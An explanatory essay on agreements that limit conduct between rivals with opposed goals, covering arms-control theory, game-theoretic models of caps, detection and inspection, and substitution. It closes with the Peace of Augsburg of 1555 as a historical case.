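# Agreements that limit conduct between rivals with opposed goals

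## What a conduct limit between rivals is

A *conduct limit* is a rule that rivals agree on, which forbids or caps certain actions without asking anyone to change their goals. The rivals may be states, churches or companies, and on the matter in dispute, one side's success is still the other's failure. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union capped some of their missiles during the Cold War, but neither government gave up its aims in Europe or Asia as a result. Arms control is the best-known kind of conduct limit, but the term also covers rules that don't involve weapons.

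The agreement can be a signed treaty or something much looser. The economist Thomas Schelling described an example of the looser kind in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), first printed in 1960. At that time, neither superpower had openly tested a nuclear weapon for a while. No written agreement bound them, and each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. Schelling counted this as arms control because the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does is also the main thing that keeps a signed treaty in force.

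A peace settlement differs from a conduct limit because it resolves the dispute itself. O'Hanlon (2025) favours exploring settlements for at least some of China's and Russia's territorial disputes, which include those over Taiwan and Ukraine, arguing that a war over modest stakes could escalate into a great-power war. In an alliance, the parties pursue shared goals, usually against someone else. In a surrender, one side gives up the contest and accepts the winner's terms.

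A conduct limit in the strict sense binds rivals who could each have carried on without it. Surrender terms are the hardest to separate from such limits. Victors have sometimes let an enemy who surrendered on conditions keep a few defensive weapons as a hedge against the victor breaking its word, which Schelling called a kind of asymmetrical disarmament scheme. The limits that the Treaty of Versailles placed on German military power also look much like arms control, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) classes them as an early form of it. They are not conduct limits in the strict sense, because Germany had lost the war and was in no position to refuse.

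### Five kinds

Conduct limits differ in what they forbid, and most of them fall into one of five kinds:

- Limits on use leave a weapon in the arsenal and forbid employing it. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other's armies in the Second World War.
- Limits on possession forbid having the thing at all. Under the INF Treaty of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
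- Limits on quantity set a ceiling. The naval powers that met in Washington in 1922 capped their numbers of battleships.
- Limits on behaviour at close quarters are traffic rules for forces that meet. By 1960 American bombers on patrol were staying on their own side of certain lines that the Soviets could recognise.
- Duties to notify forbid doing something unannounced. In 1988 the two superpowers agreed to give each other at least a day's warning of long-range missile launches.

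Other classifications exist. For example, the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament* gives demilitarised territory its own heading, though a demilitarised strip is also a ban on possession that applies in one place.

Some kinds of limit need more negotiation than others. Schelling found that the superpowers' unwritten understandings concerned what each side did with its weapons more than which weapons it owned. He explained that each side has to infer an unwritten limit from the other's behaviour, so the limit has to follow an obvious line, such as the one between none and some, or between land and water. Two enemies in a limited war can converge on "no nuclear weapons" without talking, but they are much less likely to converge on a rule about which sizes of weapon are acceptable against which targets.

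### Pure conflict and mixed motives

Two rivals with opposed goals can both gain from a limit in some cases but not in others. Schelling (1960) illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one, they have nothing to discuss. But if both lose unless they get off at the same station, and each prefers a different one, they badly need some understanding even though they still disagree about who should do better.

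The same contrast can arise within a single dispute. Suppose states A and B both claim a province worth 10 to either, and each can use a certain weapon or hold it back. If both use it, or neither does, each has an even chance of getting the province, so each side's average payoff is 5. If only one uses it, that side's chance rises to 80 per cent. Assume for now that fighting doesn't reduce either side's payoff. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

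| | B holds back | B uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A uses it | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to 10, so this is pure conflict, which game theorists also call zero-sum (subtract 5 from each payoff and every cell adds up to zero). For an agreement to leave both sides better off than they are in any given cell, its payoffs would have to add up to more than 10, and no cell or average of cells does. Banning the weapon leaves both states with 5, the same as they get without the ban. Any other rule that helped A would hurt B by the same amount, so B would be right to refuse anything A was keen to propose.

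The result needs slightly more than opposite rankings, as Schelling notes in a footnote. Suppose the first outcome gives one side 10 and the other 0, the second gives each side 4, and the third gives the first side 0 and the other 10. The sides rank these outcomes in reverse order, yet both would rather toss a coin between the first and third, for an average of 5 each, than accept the second. In a strictly pure conflict, the two sides' payoffs add up to the same total for every outcome, and so do their average payoffs from any gamble between outcomes.

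Now let the weapon do damage. Each state that uses it destroys things worth 4 to the other, and nothing else changes.

| | B holds back | B uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| A uses it | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

The province is worth the same as before, the odds are unchanged, and still only one state can have it. But without a rule, each state does better by using the weapon whatever the other does. It gets 8 rather than 5 if the other refrains, and 1 rather than −2 if the other uses it. Both therefore end up with 1, while a ban that both kept would give each of them 5. Schelling called this a mixed-motive game, in which the sides rank some pairs of outcomes in opposite order and at least one pair in the same order. Here, both prefer 5, 5 to 1, 1. The ban does not enforce itself, because a state that breaks it while the other complies still gets 8. Whether repeated dealings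 can remove that temptation is a separate problem.

Real rivalries almost always look like the second table. Schelling thought that pure conflict would arise in a war of complete extermination and "otherwise not even in war". He added that a conflict is no longer pure once either side can threaten damage or offer compensation.

The plainest reason for rivals to agree on limits is that war is destructive. Powell (2006) describes fighting as shrinking the pie, so some division of the larger pie before the war would usually have given each side more than it has afterwards. The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) is why wars happen anyway. Both sides also dislike accidents. Schelling listed false alarms, panic, misunderstanding, loss of control, and third parties who might drag the superpowers into a war that neither had planned. Rivals also share an interest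 in avoiding outright disaster. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in Geneva in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", they were describing the outcome both ranked last. Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes their sentence as its starting point.

Rivals do not need to trust each other to agree on such limits. Schelling suspected that pretending to trust each other would make agreement harder, and he pointed out that ancient despots who hated one another exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass.

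Rivals who both want to avoid disaster will not always want to limit it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes how a government could have a tactical interest in keeping a possible war unrestrained. American willingness to answer a local attack with atomic weapons depended on how confident the United States was that the exchange would stay limited. The Soviet Union might therefore refuse even to discuss limits, accepting that any war would be worse in order to make the United States more hesitant.

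### Schelling and Halperin's three aims

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin built a theory of arms control on this mixture of motives in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, credits them with the most widely used definition of the term. They start from the premise that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Arms control therefore aims to reduce the chance of a war that neither side wants, limit the destruction if war comes, and reduce the cost and risk of preparing for it.

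In a 1960 essay, Schelling described how limits might reduce the likelihood of war, its destructiveness and the cost of arms. War becomes less likely if both sides give up some of their capacity for surprise attack, because an advantage in striking first makes war more likely even when both sides have it. War becomes less destructive if each side has thought beforehand about sparing cities and about how to stop. Schelling doubted that a country losing a nuclear war could even prove it was surrendering. On cost, suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has fewer than twice as many missiles. If each knows how many the other has, both can settle at a modest number, but a side that has to guess may build without limit. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the American president, complained in his foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that each superpower was in effect running an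 arms race with itself.

This position was less obvious then than it sounds now. According to Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), people in the late 1950s treated disarmament and military policy as separate, if not opposed, subjects, and anyone who claimed a common interest with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on communism. Schelling and Halperin held that the common interest lay in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. They also held that good arms control and good military strategy should have much the same aims, so arms control need not mean fewer arms. Schelling's *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) leaves open whether the level of armament would fall at all.

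The three aims can conflict. Forces that can survive a surprise attack may cost more than forces that cannot. Schelling and Halperin admitted, in a passage that Jervis quotes, that if fear of total war helps prevent local wars, an agreement that makes escalation less likely may make local war more likely. They thought this could be a reasonable trade-off.

Governments also negotiate limits for different reasons. Maurer distinguishes agreements meant to reduce arms and the influence of those who promote them, agreements meant to remove dangerous incentives, and agreements meant to lock in an advantage over a rival. He argues that successful treaties have usually served several of these purposes at once. Both sides can still gain from such agreements, but signing one is weak evidence that a government wants to cooperate more generally.

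### Two senses of stability, and three questions

Writers on arms control use "stability" in two senses. They call an agreement stable if it lasts, and a rivalry stable if it is unlikely to end in war or disaster. Schelling uses the word both ways within a few pages, first for a halt to nuclear testing that would last and later for submarines that could survive an attack and so did not need to fire early.

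For the second kind, a limit can raise the probability of enemy attack at which striking first looks better than waiting. Let peace be worth P to a government, striking first F, and suffering the first blow S, with P the highest and S the lowest. If the government puts the chance of an imminent enemy attack at p, waiting is worth (1 − p)P + pS, and striking looks better once p exceeds (P − F)/(P − S). With P at 10, F at 2 and S at 0, the government strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. A limit on first-strike weapons that lowered F to 1 would raise the threshold to 90 per cent.

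Jervis objects that analysts usually look at the gap between F and S and neglect P. A government that expects to do badly out of peace may value it at only 4, and with F back at 2 its threshold drops to 50 per cent. How a government values peace depends a good deal on the political dispute, which a conduct limit does not try to settle. Jervis thinks most wars come from such disputes, and he finds it hard to name even one war that both sides would have called off, immediately after it began, in return for the status quo. This is a serious objection to expecting too much from limits, but it applies less to their value in a nuclear crisis, where he grants that the theory has a large measure of validity.

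Either of the two kinds of stability can exist without the other. Rivals may keep an agreement for decades while shifting their competition to areas it doesn't restrict, and an agreement that collapses may first have helped two governments through a few dangerous years. Jervis adds that leaders who thought crises were quite safe would feel freer to provoke them.

It makes sense to ask whether a conduct limit lasted, whether the forbidden conduct fell, and whether the wider rivalry became less dangerous. The first question can mostly be answered from dates. The second requires a guess about what the sides would have done without the agreement. Jervis suspects that the restraints of the Second World War, on gas and for a time on bombing cities, arose partly because one side or the other misjudged its own interests. The third is harder still, because a less dangerous rivalry can also lead to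 agreements. In Jervis's account, the enormous obstacles to arms control under Brezhnev vanished with Gorbachev's changes inside the Soviet Union, so the treaties of those years may have resulted from the thaw at least as much as they caused it.

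## Why opposed rivals can both gain from a limit, and when they keep it

In the province example, a ban on the weapon left both states better off, but each could gain by breaking it. It is easier to see how strong that temptation is, and what might restrain it, when each side can choose how much effort to spend.

### One contest, worked through

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100 to either of them, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If A spends 30 and B spends 10, A wins three times out of four. Neither side gets its effort back, even if it loses. Economists call this a contest, and Gordon Tullock used a rule of this kind in 1980 to study lobbying. If A spends a and B spends b, A can expect

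100 × a/(a + b) − a.

With no limit, each side spends 25. One more unit of effort would then raise a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1, the same as the unit costs. If both spent less, each would gain by spending more. At 10 each, for example, an extra unit would add about 2.4 points. Each side wins half the time, so it expects 50 minus the 25 it spent, or 25. Together the rivals spend half the value of the prize, and neither has better odds than if both had spent almost nothing.

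Suppose they agree that neither will spend more than 5. The odds are still even, but each side now expects 50 − 5 = 45. Both still want the whole prize and only one will get it, yet each is better off by 20. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), which compares two historical arms races, similarly argues that however much real rivals want an advantage, each would like to pursue it at less cost.

This assumes that the rivals care about what they end up with. If each cared only about how far ahead of the other it was, they would be in pure conflict again, and the cap would be worth nothing to either because the expected gap is zero with or without it.

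A side that breaks the cap while the other keeps to 5 does best by spending about 17.4. It then wins about 78 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of about 60.3. The side that complied has an expected payoff of only 17.4, less than it would have had with no agreement. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 45, 45 | 17.4, 60.3 |
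| A breaks it | 60.3, 17.4 | 25, 25 |

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, as the political scientist Oye (1985) describes it, each side most prefers to break the deal alone, then mutual restraint, then mutual lack of restraint, and least prefers to be the only one to comply. *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* introduces a set of essays on how states cooperate with no authority above them. In it, Oye warns that many rivalries don't have this structure. In what he calls Deadlock, at least one side prefers unrestrained competition to mutual restraint, so there is no bargain to find. He cites Harrison Wagner's advice that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the sides missed a common interest.

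The danger of disaster changes the ordering in another way. Suppose unrestrained competition by both sides also carries a risk of war that lowers each side's payoff by 10 on average. The bottom right cell falls to 15, 15, which is worse than complying alone. Oye calls this Chicken, after the drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Both sides now have more to gain from a limit, but a side that answers a breach in kind also hurts itself, so its threat to retaliate is harder to believe.

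### Repeated rounds and slow detection

In a single round of the original contest, the cap fails for the same reason as the weapons ban. It can hold if the rivals keep meeting, with a new prize worth 100 in every round. Suppose both sides keep the cap until one breaches it, then return to unlimited spending for good.

Let w be the weight that a side puts on the next round compared with this one. A weight of 0.9 means that 100 in the next round counts as much as 90 now. The weight reflects both how patient a government is and how likely it thinks it is that there will be a next round. Keeping the cap is worth 45 in every round, which adds up to 45/(1 − w). Breaking it is worth 60.3 once and 25 in every later round, or 60.3 + 25w/(1 − w). Compliance pays when

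45/(1 − w) ≥ 60.3 + 25w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ (60.3 − 45)/(60.3 − 25), or about 0.43. If both sides put at least that much weight on the next round, the agreement is self-enforcing: each keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

The punishment can be temporary. With a weight of 0.9, the side that cheated loses 0.9 × 20 = 18 from even one round of unlimited spending, which is more than the 15.3 it gained. The rivals could then go back to the cap. A response that both sides expect to be temporary is probably easier to carry out than one that ends the agreement, though it leaves less margin for error.

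Tighter caps save more but are harder to keep. A cap of 1 would give each side 49 per round, but the best breach would yield 81, so both sides would keep the cap only if they put a weight of at least 0.57 on the next round. With a cap of 10, a weight of 0.31 is enough. Rivals who aren't sure how much the other cares about the future may therefore do better with a looser limit.

This assumes that each side sees a breach by the end of the round in which it happens. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, suggest in a note that if one side can respond to the other's move after a week, the analyst should treat each week as one round. If it takes longer to notice cheating than to respond to it, the cheater collects 60.3 for several rounds before the other side responds. With k such rounds, compliance pays only if w to the power k is at least 0.43.

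With a weight of 0.9, a rival does better to keep the deal if it could cheat undetected for seven rounds, but not for eight, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48 and 0.9⁸ is just under the threshold. Keeping the cap for ever is worth a total of 450, while cheating is worth about 434 if it goes unanswered for seven rounds and about 451 for eight. These totals are close, so a rival's guess about how long it could hide a violation matters a great deal.

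Detection doesn't have to be certain, either. Suppose the complying side has a fixed chance of discovering the breach in each round, and unlimited spending follows once it does. With the same weight of 0.9, a chance of about 8.5 per cent per round is enough to make cheating unattractive. A government can deter violations despite a fairly high risk of missing one in any given year, as long as a violation must continue for many years to pay off and the government could still respond at the end of them.

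Downs and his co-authors also list problems that the arithmetic leaves out. Intelligence may be wrong, and a government may misread what it sees, deliberately misrepresent its plans, or not fully control its forces. A false alarm would end this deal just as a real violation would. Oye adds that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. One reason is that when a side answers a breach by raising its own effort, it also hurts rivals who complied.

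### A prize that someone wins once and for all

In these calculations, the rivals keep the cap only because of later rounds. If there is only one prize and one side wins it for good, the next round has zero weight. Breaking the cap is then worth 60.3 and keeping it 45. Each side knows that the other faces the same choice, so both break it and spend 25.

Uncertainty about whether the rivalry will continue reduces the weight a government gives to future rounds. Suppose its patience alone would give them a weight of 0.9. If it thinks there is an even chance that this round will end the rivalry, the weight drops to 0.45, which is barely enough to sustain the deal. If it puts that chance at 60 per cent, the weight is 0.36 and the deal fails. A final round that everyone can foresee does more damage. Both sides will break the cap in that round, so neither has a reason to keep it in the round before,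 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A limit can still hold in a one-off race if a rival can respond before anyone wins the prize. Effort usually takes time to build up. If B can see A going beyond 5 and match it before the contest is decided, A gets 25 from the breach instead of 60.3, which is less than the 45 it gets by keeping the limit. The limit therefore depends on the response window, the time a side has to detect a breach and answer it before the lead becomes decisive. A long enough window can sustain the deal without any later rounds. If the window is shorter than the time it takes to notice the breach, no threat about the future will sustain it.

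Models of a pause in AI development have to assume something about when rivals would keep to it. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, argues that the comparison with nuclear arms control is limited, because some of those agreements rested partly on acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, while an AI race that could produce a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

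### When the balance of power shifts

The rivals have been equally strong so far. Suppose a new technology allows A to produce each unit of effort at 40 per cent of B's cost. Without a cap, A would now put in about 51 units and B about 20.4, at a cost of about 20.4 to each. A would win about 71 per cent of the time and expect a net gain of about 51, while B would expect about 8. Under the old cap of 5 units each, A still wins only half the time and spends 2, so it expects 48. A therefore leaves the agreement, even though it could see every violation immediately and cares a great deal about the future. Under the old cap, the game has become what Oye calls Deadlock.

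The deal weakens well before that point. When A's cost is half of B's, A still prefers the cap, getting 47.5 with it and 44.4 without it. But A's best breach would now yield about 70.9, so A would need to put a weight of at least 0.88 on the next round to keep to the cap, up from 0.43. At a weight of 0.9, the agreement no longer holds if cheating goes undetected for two rounds.

A different agreement could still work. Suppose A's cost is 0.4 and the sides raise A's cap to 6.5 but leave B's at 5. A then expects about 53.9 and B about 38.5. Both do better than they would without a deal, and at a weight of 0.9 neither gains by cheating. B won't like getting less than the 45 it used to expect, but without the new terms it would expect only 8.

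Renegotiation can fail because B may see the shift coming and have no reason to believe that A will offer such terms once it is ahead. A could then hold out for an agreement that leaves B barely above 8. Suppose that going to war now, while the sides are still equal, would give each side an average of 30 per round. Both would prefer the redrawn caps to this war, but A can't bind itself today to be generous later, so B may choose to fight.

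Rivals face what Fearon called a commitment problem when they know of a bargain that both prefer to war, but at least one of them would have a reason to break it later. Fearon described three kinds: preventive war, pre-emptive attack where striking first brings an advantage, and bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. Powell argued that all three share the same mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war.

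Both adjectives matter for conduct limits. If A's costs fell a little each year, the sides could adjust the caps just as gradually, and B would never face a sudden drop from 45 to 8. When technology is changing, an agreement with regular revisions is probably safer than a rigid one, although each revision gives the stronger side a chance to ask for more. A limit can also cause the shift itself if it requires a side to give up something it could not rebuild in time.

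### Caps between unequal rivals

A cap on what each side may spend reduces total spending in the contest above, but Che and Gale (1998) showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that a cap can also increase it.

Che and Gale looked at an all-pay auction, in which the higher spender always wins and both sides lose what they spent. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger side and 40 to the weaker. The weaker side will never spend more than 40, and the stronger side could always outspend it. In equilibrium both sides have to be unpredictable, because a side with predictable spending would either lose to a slightly higher bid or spend more than it needed to. The stronger side spends between 0 and 40, and 20 on average. The weaker side is discouraged enough to stay out 60 per cent of the time, and it spends 8 on average. Che and Gale's formula for average total spending is v₂(v₁ + v₂)/2v₁,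 where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the prize to the stronger and weaker sides. Here it gives 40 × 140/200 = 28.

With a cap of 18, the stronger side can no longer outspend an opponent who spends the full 18. If both sides spend 18, they tie, and each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 40 to the weaker side, so an even chance is worth 20, and it is willing to spend 18 every time. Total spending is then 36.

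| | No cap | Cap of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's average spending | 20 | 18 |
| Weaker side's average spending | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 28 | 36 |
| Stronger side's chance of winning | 80% | 50% |
| Stronger side's expected payoff | 60 | 32 |
| Weaker side's expected payoff | 0 | 2 |

In this example, any cap between 14 and 20 raises the total, one between 20 and 40 leaves it unchanged, and one below 14 reduces it. Che and Gale thought the result might extend to research and development, where limiting each competitor's spending could increase total spending and bring the innovation sooner.

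This result is probably less worrying for rivals considering a limit than it first appears, because the stronger side would refuse. It expects 60 without a cap, and even a cap of zero would give it only an even chance of 100, or 50 on average. Che and Gale studied a cap that a legislature imposes on lobbyists without needing their consent. The result is more relevant when an outside authority sets the limit, or when a side agrees to one without realising that it is the stronger.

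Whether a cap raises total spending also depends on how decisive a small lead is. The cap raises it when spending slightly more than the other side wins everything, but lowers it when each side's chance of winning is again its share of total spending. In that second case, with the prize still worth 100 to one side and 40 to the other, total spending is about 28.6 without a cap and about 26.8 with a cap of 18, and every tighter cap lowers it further.

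Other economists have also narrowed the result. Kaplan and Wettstein's comment, *Caps on Political Lobbying* (2005), assumes that a side can exceed the cap at a cost. If that cost rises smoothly, the cap has no effect on competition, and Che and Gale acknowledge this in their 2006 reply, which has the same title. They also show that the original result can still hold if the penalty is something like prison instead of money and the two sides have different costs to begin with. Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular case but always lowers expected spending when judged in advance. In *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), where the politician may favour one lobbyist's position, tightening a binding cap always reduces expected contributions.

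There is little direct evidence. Che and Gale pointed out that spending on American congressional races had doubled since Congress limited contributions, but they did not treat this as proof, because other things had also changed and donors could get around the limits.

### Inspection and secrets

A rival that could watch everything the other did would have little trouble enforcing a cap. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals may refuse inspections because any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that the inspecting side can use against them.

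In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches it. The watching state can respond to arming with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, all of which are costly. The alternative is a deal, in which the first state stays unarmed and the second gives it better terms on the matters they dispute. Coe and Vaynman derive two conditions for the deal to work when inspections are needed:

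- The inspections must make cheating likely enough to be discovered that the arming state would not try it. They call this the transparency requirement.
- The inspections must not give the watching state so much useful military information that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. They call this the security requirement.

In the contest, with a weight of 0.9 on the next round, inspectors need at least an 8.5 per cent chance per round of catching a breach. But what they learn about the other side's bases and weaknesses may also make their own government's effort more effective, which is equivalent to lowering its cost. If that cost falls below about 0.45 of its original level, the government would rather abandon the cap and compete. Some level of inspection may catch breaches often enough without revealing that much. If none does, no deal is possible, however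 much both sides would save.

Coe and Vaynman find that without the second problem, the rivals can always make a deal, no matter how tempting it is to cheat or how slowly the watching state would respond. If that state sees the violation the moment it starts, it is in the same position as without a deal, and both sides have saved the cost of arming in the meantime. The result assumes that keeping the deal doesn't itself leave the watching state less prepared. A state that had let its factories close or its engineers leave would start its response from further behind. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

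The model predicts that rivals will limit weapons they can monitor from outside, will allow inspections that expose little else, and will otherwise fail to agree. Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of negotiations.

The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself, though many observers took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security, and almost all the obstructed visits involved that office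 or his palaces. On captured recordings, his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

Between the world wars, governments discussed limits on land and air forces but did not agree on any. Spies alone could not verify a limit, because civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft. Allied inspections in Germany after 1918 had shown that closer supervision could verify one. But Britain objected to having inspectors on its own territory because they would have seen how small its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and the government worried that France would stop believing the promise if it learned this. Limits on battleships were easier to verify, because anyone could see a shipyard building one.

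The two rounds of INF negotiations over land-based missiles provide the clearest comparison, since they covered the same weapons. Between 1980 and 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have opened secret American facilities to Soviet inspectors. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators settled on intrusive inspections with much narrower access, and the treaty followed. At a missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

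These cases make it hard to dismiss the fear of spying as an excuse, but they are less convincing as evidence that it is the main reason arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure includes arming that governments might have done even if inspections had carried no risk.

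Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group proved this at modest cost when it searched the country after the invasion. But by then the government had fallen, and it is less clear that inspectors could have done the same while it still ran the ministries and the police.

Politics also played a part in the INF case. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders dropped their objections after deciding that the military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman think that arms control is controversial at home only because the trade-off is usually severe. In this case, during the thaw under Gorbachev, political leaders changed their minds about how severe it was. *To Arms Control or Not* also suggests that politics matters. It compares the Soviet-American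 nuclear competition, which produced many negotiations, with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, which produced none. The difference comes from how closely the rivals tied the arms race to the rest of their diplomacy, not from the quality of each side's intelligence. This is only one pair of cases, but it suggests that being able to monitor a limit safely may not be enough to get governments to negotiate one.

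Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the problem: a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, better sensors that work from outside the country, and more open societies, where inspectors would find fewer secrets. But Iraq had reason to distrust an international inspectorate that the CIA had penetrated. And *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and artificial intelligence may help governments both check compliance and find targets, so better technology won't always make agreement easier.

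Whether rivals can agree on a limit also depends on the technology being limited. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) find that agreement is easiest when the military version is easy to tell apart from the civilian one and few other industries use the technology, as with long-range ballistic missiles. When the military version looks like widely used civilian equipment, inspectors have to visit many more places and will see much more that is unrelated to the agreement.

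### Substitution

A limit covers only some of the ways rivals compete. They may spend what they save on the others, which can cancel part or all of the benefit.

The cap of 5 can save less if each side can also spend on a second kind of effort that the agreement doesn't mention. If that kind is just as effective per unit of cost, each side spends 5 on the first and 20 on the second, so its total is back at 25 and the agreement saves nothing. If the second kind is half as effective, each side spends 15 on it, for a total of 20. Each then expects 30, which is better than the 25 it would expect without the agreement but far short of 45. If the second kind is a quarter as effective, each expects 40. At a fifth or less, neither side spends anything on it, and each expects the full 45.

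A limit saves the most when it covers something hard to replace. But after an agreement, engineers and officers have a reason to improve the alternatives, and an option that was a quarter as good when the sides signed may be nearly as good ten years later. The savings can then disappear without either side breaking a rule. The standard examples are cruisers after the battleship limits and multiple warheads after the missile limits. Coe and Vaynman conclude that governments spent less on large warships for over a decade under the interwar naval treaties, even as other arming continued.

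Substitution also affects the risk of war. A shift from vulnerable missiles to submarines may make a crisis safer even if it saves no money, while rivals who spend less may end up competing with weapons that are quicker to use or harder to control. If one side is much better at the alternative, substitution will also change the balance of power, which affects the agreement in the ways described above.

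A broader limit leaves fewer alternatives, but it is usually harder to agree on and to verify. As an extreme case, Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, military and civilian. This would have slowed the creation of mechanised armies, but it would also have deprived every country of cars and tractors. Violations would have been easy to spot, since nobody would have had to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

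Because rivals need to verify that a limit is being kept, they may mostly limit what they can see from outside. Competition will then tend to move towards things that are harder to see, and each side may know less about the other's strength than it did before the agreement.

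## The Peace of Augsburg: Catholics and Lutherans, 1555 to 1648

The Holy Roman Empire was a union of several hundred principalities, bishoprics and cities, most of them German, under an elected emperor. Its Catholics and Lutherans each believed that the other's faith was false, that it should disappear from the Empire, and that a good ruler had a duty to suppress it. This left them less room to compromise than two states that both want a province, which can at least consider dividing it. The two sides had fought two wars in the ten years before their representatives met at Augsburg in 1555. There they agreed to stop fighting over religion, and the Empire had no general religious war for about sixty years.

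### What the estates agreed

The Empire's estates were the princes, bishops and cities with a seat in its assembly, the Diet. At Augsburg they began by postponing the question of doctrine. They explain in their decree, translated in the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*, that they cannot settle it in the time they have. They also recall that they had tried for more than thirty years to make a religious peace and had only grown more mistrustful of each other.

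Catholics and Lutherans still disagreed about religion, but they agreed to limit how they treated each other. The terms appear in German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*. No estate could make war on another over religion, besiege its towns, shelter anyone who did, or cut off its food and trade. Each side promised not to force the other's estates to give up their faith. Lutheran rulers kept most of the church property they had taken before 1552, and the Empire's supreme court could not hear lawsuits about it.

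Each ruler could decide which of the two faiths his lands would follow. Brady, in *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, traces the famous summary of this rule, *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose the regime, his the religion"), to a law professor writing in 1586. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Free cities where people already practised both faiths had to keep allowing both.

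The peace also barred a ruler from winning over another ruler's subjects or protecting them against their own prince. Without this rule, a prince who could no longer invade his neighbour might easily have stirred up the neighbour's subjects instead.

Neither side gave up hope of a single church. The estates promised to keep the peace until Christians reunited, and to go on keeping it if every attempt at reunion failed. Some earlier truces were set to expire when a church council met. Leaving the end date open probably helped, because neither side could foresee when the peace would end.

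The peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans and "altogether excluded" everyone else, including Calvinists and Anabaptists. This caused little trouble in 1555, when hardly any German ruler was a Calvinist. But in the 1560s the Elector Palatine, one of the seven princes who chose the emperor, adopted Calvinism. He and later Calvinist princes had to claim that they adhered to the Lutheran confession, and their opponents could deny that the peace protected them.

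### Two terms that only one side accepted

Many German bishops and abbots also ruled territories as princes. If a bishop could turn Lutheran and keep his lands, a single conversion could take a whole territory away from the Catholic church. Ferdinand, who presided for his brother, Emperor Charles V, therefore decreed that a bishop who left Catholicism must give up his office and income at once. The cathedral clergy would then elect a Catholic to replace him. This rule became known as the ecclesiastical reservation.

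Catholics considered the ecclesiastical reservation binding law. Lutherans replied that they had never agreed to it, and the decree supports them, since Ferdinand admits in it that the two sides "could not come to an agreement" and says he is acting on the emperor's authority. Lutherans could also complain that a duke was free to convert his lands but a bishop was not. The decree also left unclear what would happen if most of the cathedral clergy changed faith along with their bishop.

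In return, Ferdinand gave the Lutherans a separate declaration that allowed Protestant nobles and townspeople in the lands of Catholic bishops to keep practising their religion. Lutherans treated this as a royal promise, but Catholics, according to Brady, rejected it as a gross violation of every ruler's right to decide the religion of his own lands. Each side therefore insisted on the exception that favoured it and refused to recognise the one that favoured its rival.

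The reservation was the more dangerous of the two because it affected future power. Three of the seven electors were archbishops, and a fourth, the king of Bohemia, was also Catholic. If one archbishop turned Protestant and kept his seat, Protestants would have the votes to choose the next emperor. As in Fearon's example of Czechoslovakia, the sides were bargaining over future bargaining power. The reservation protected the Catholic majority, but it was the term the two sides had failed to agree on.

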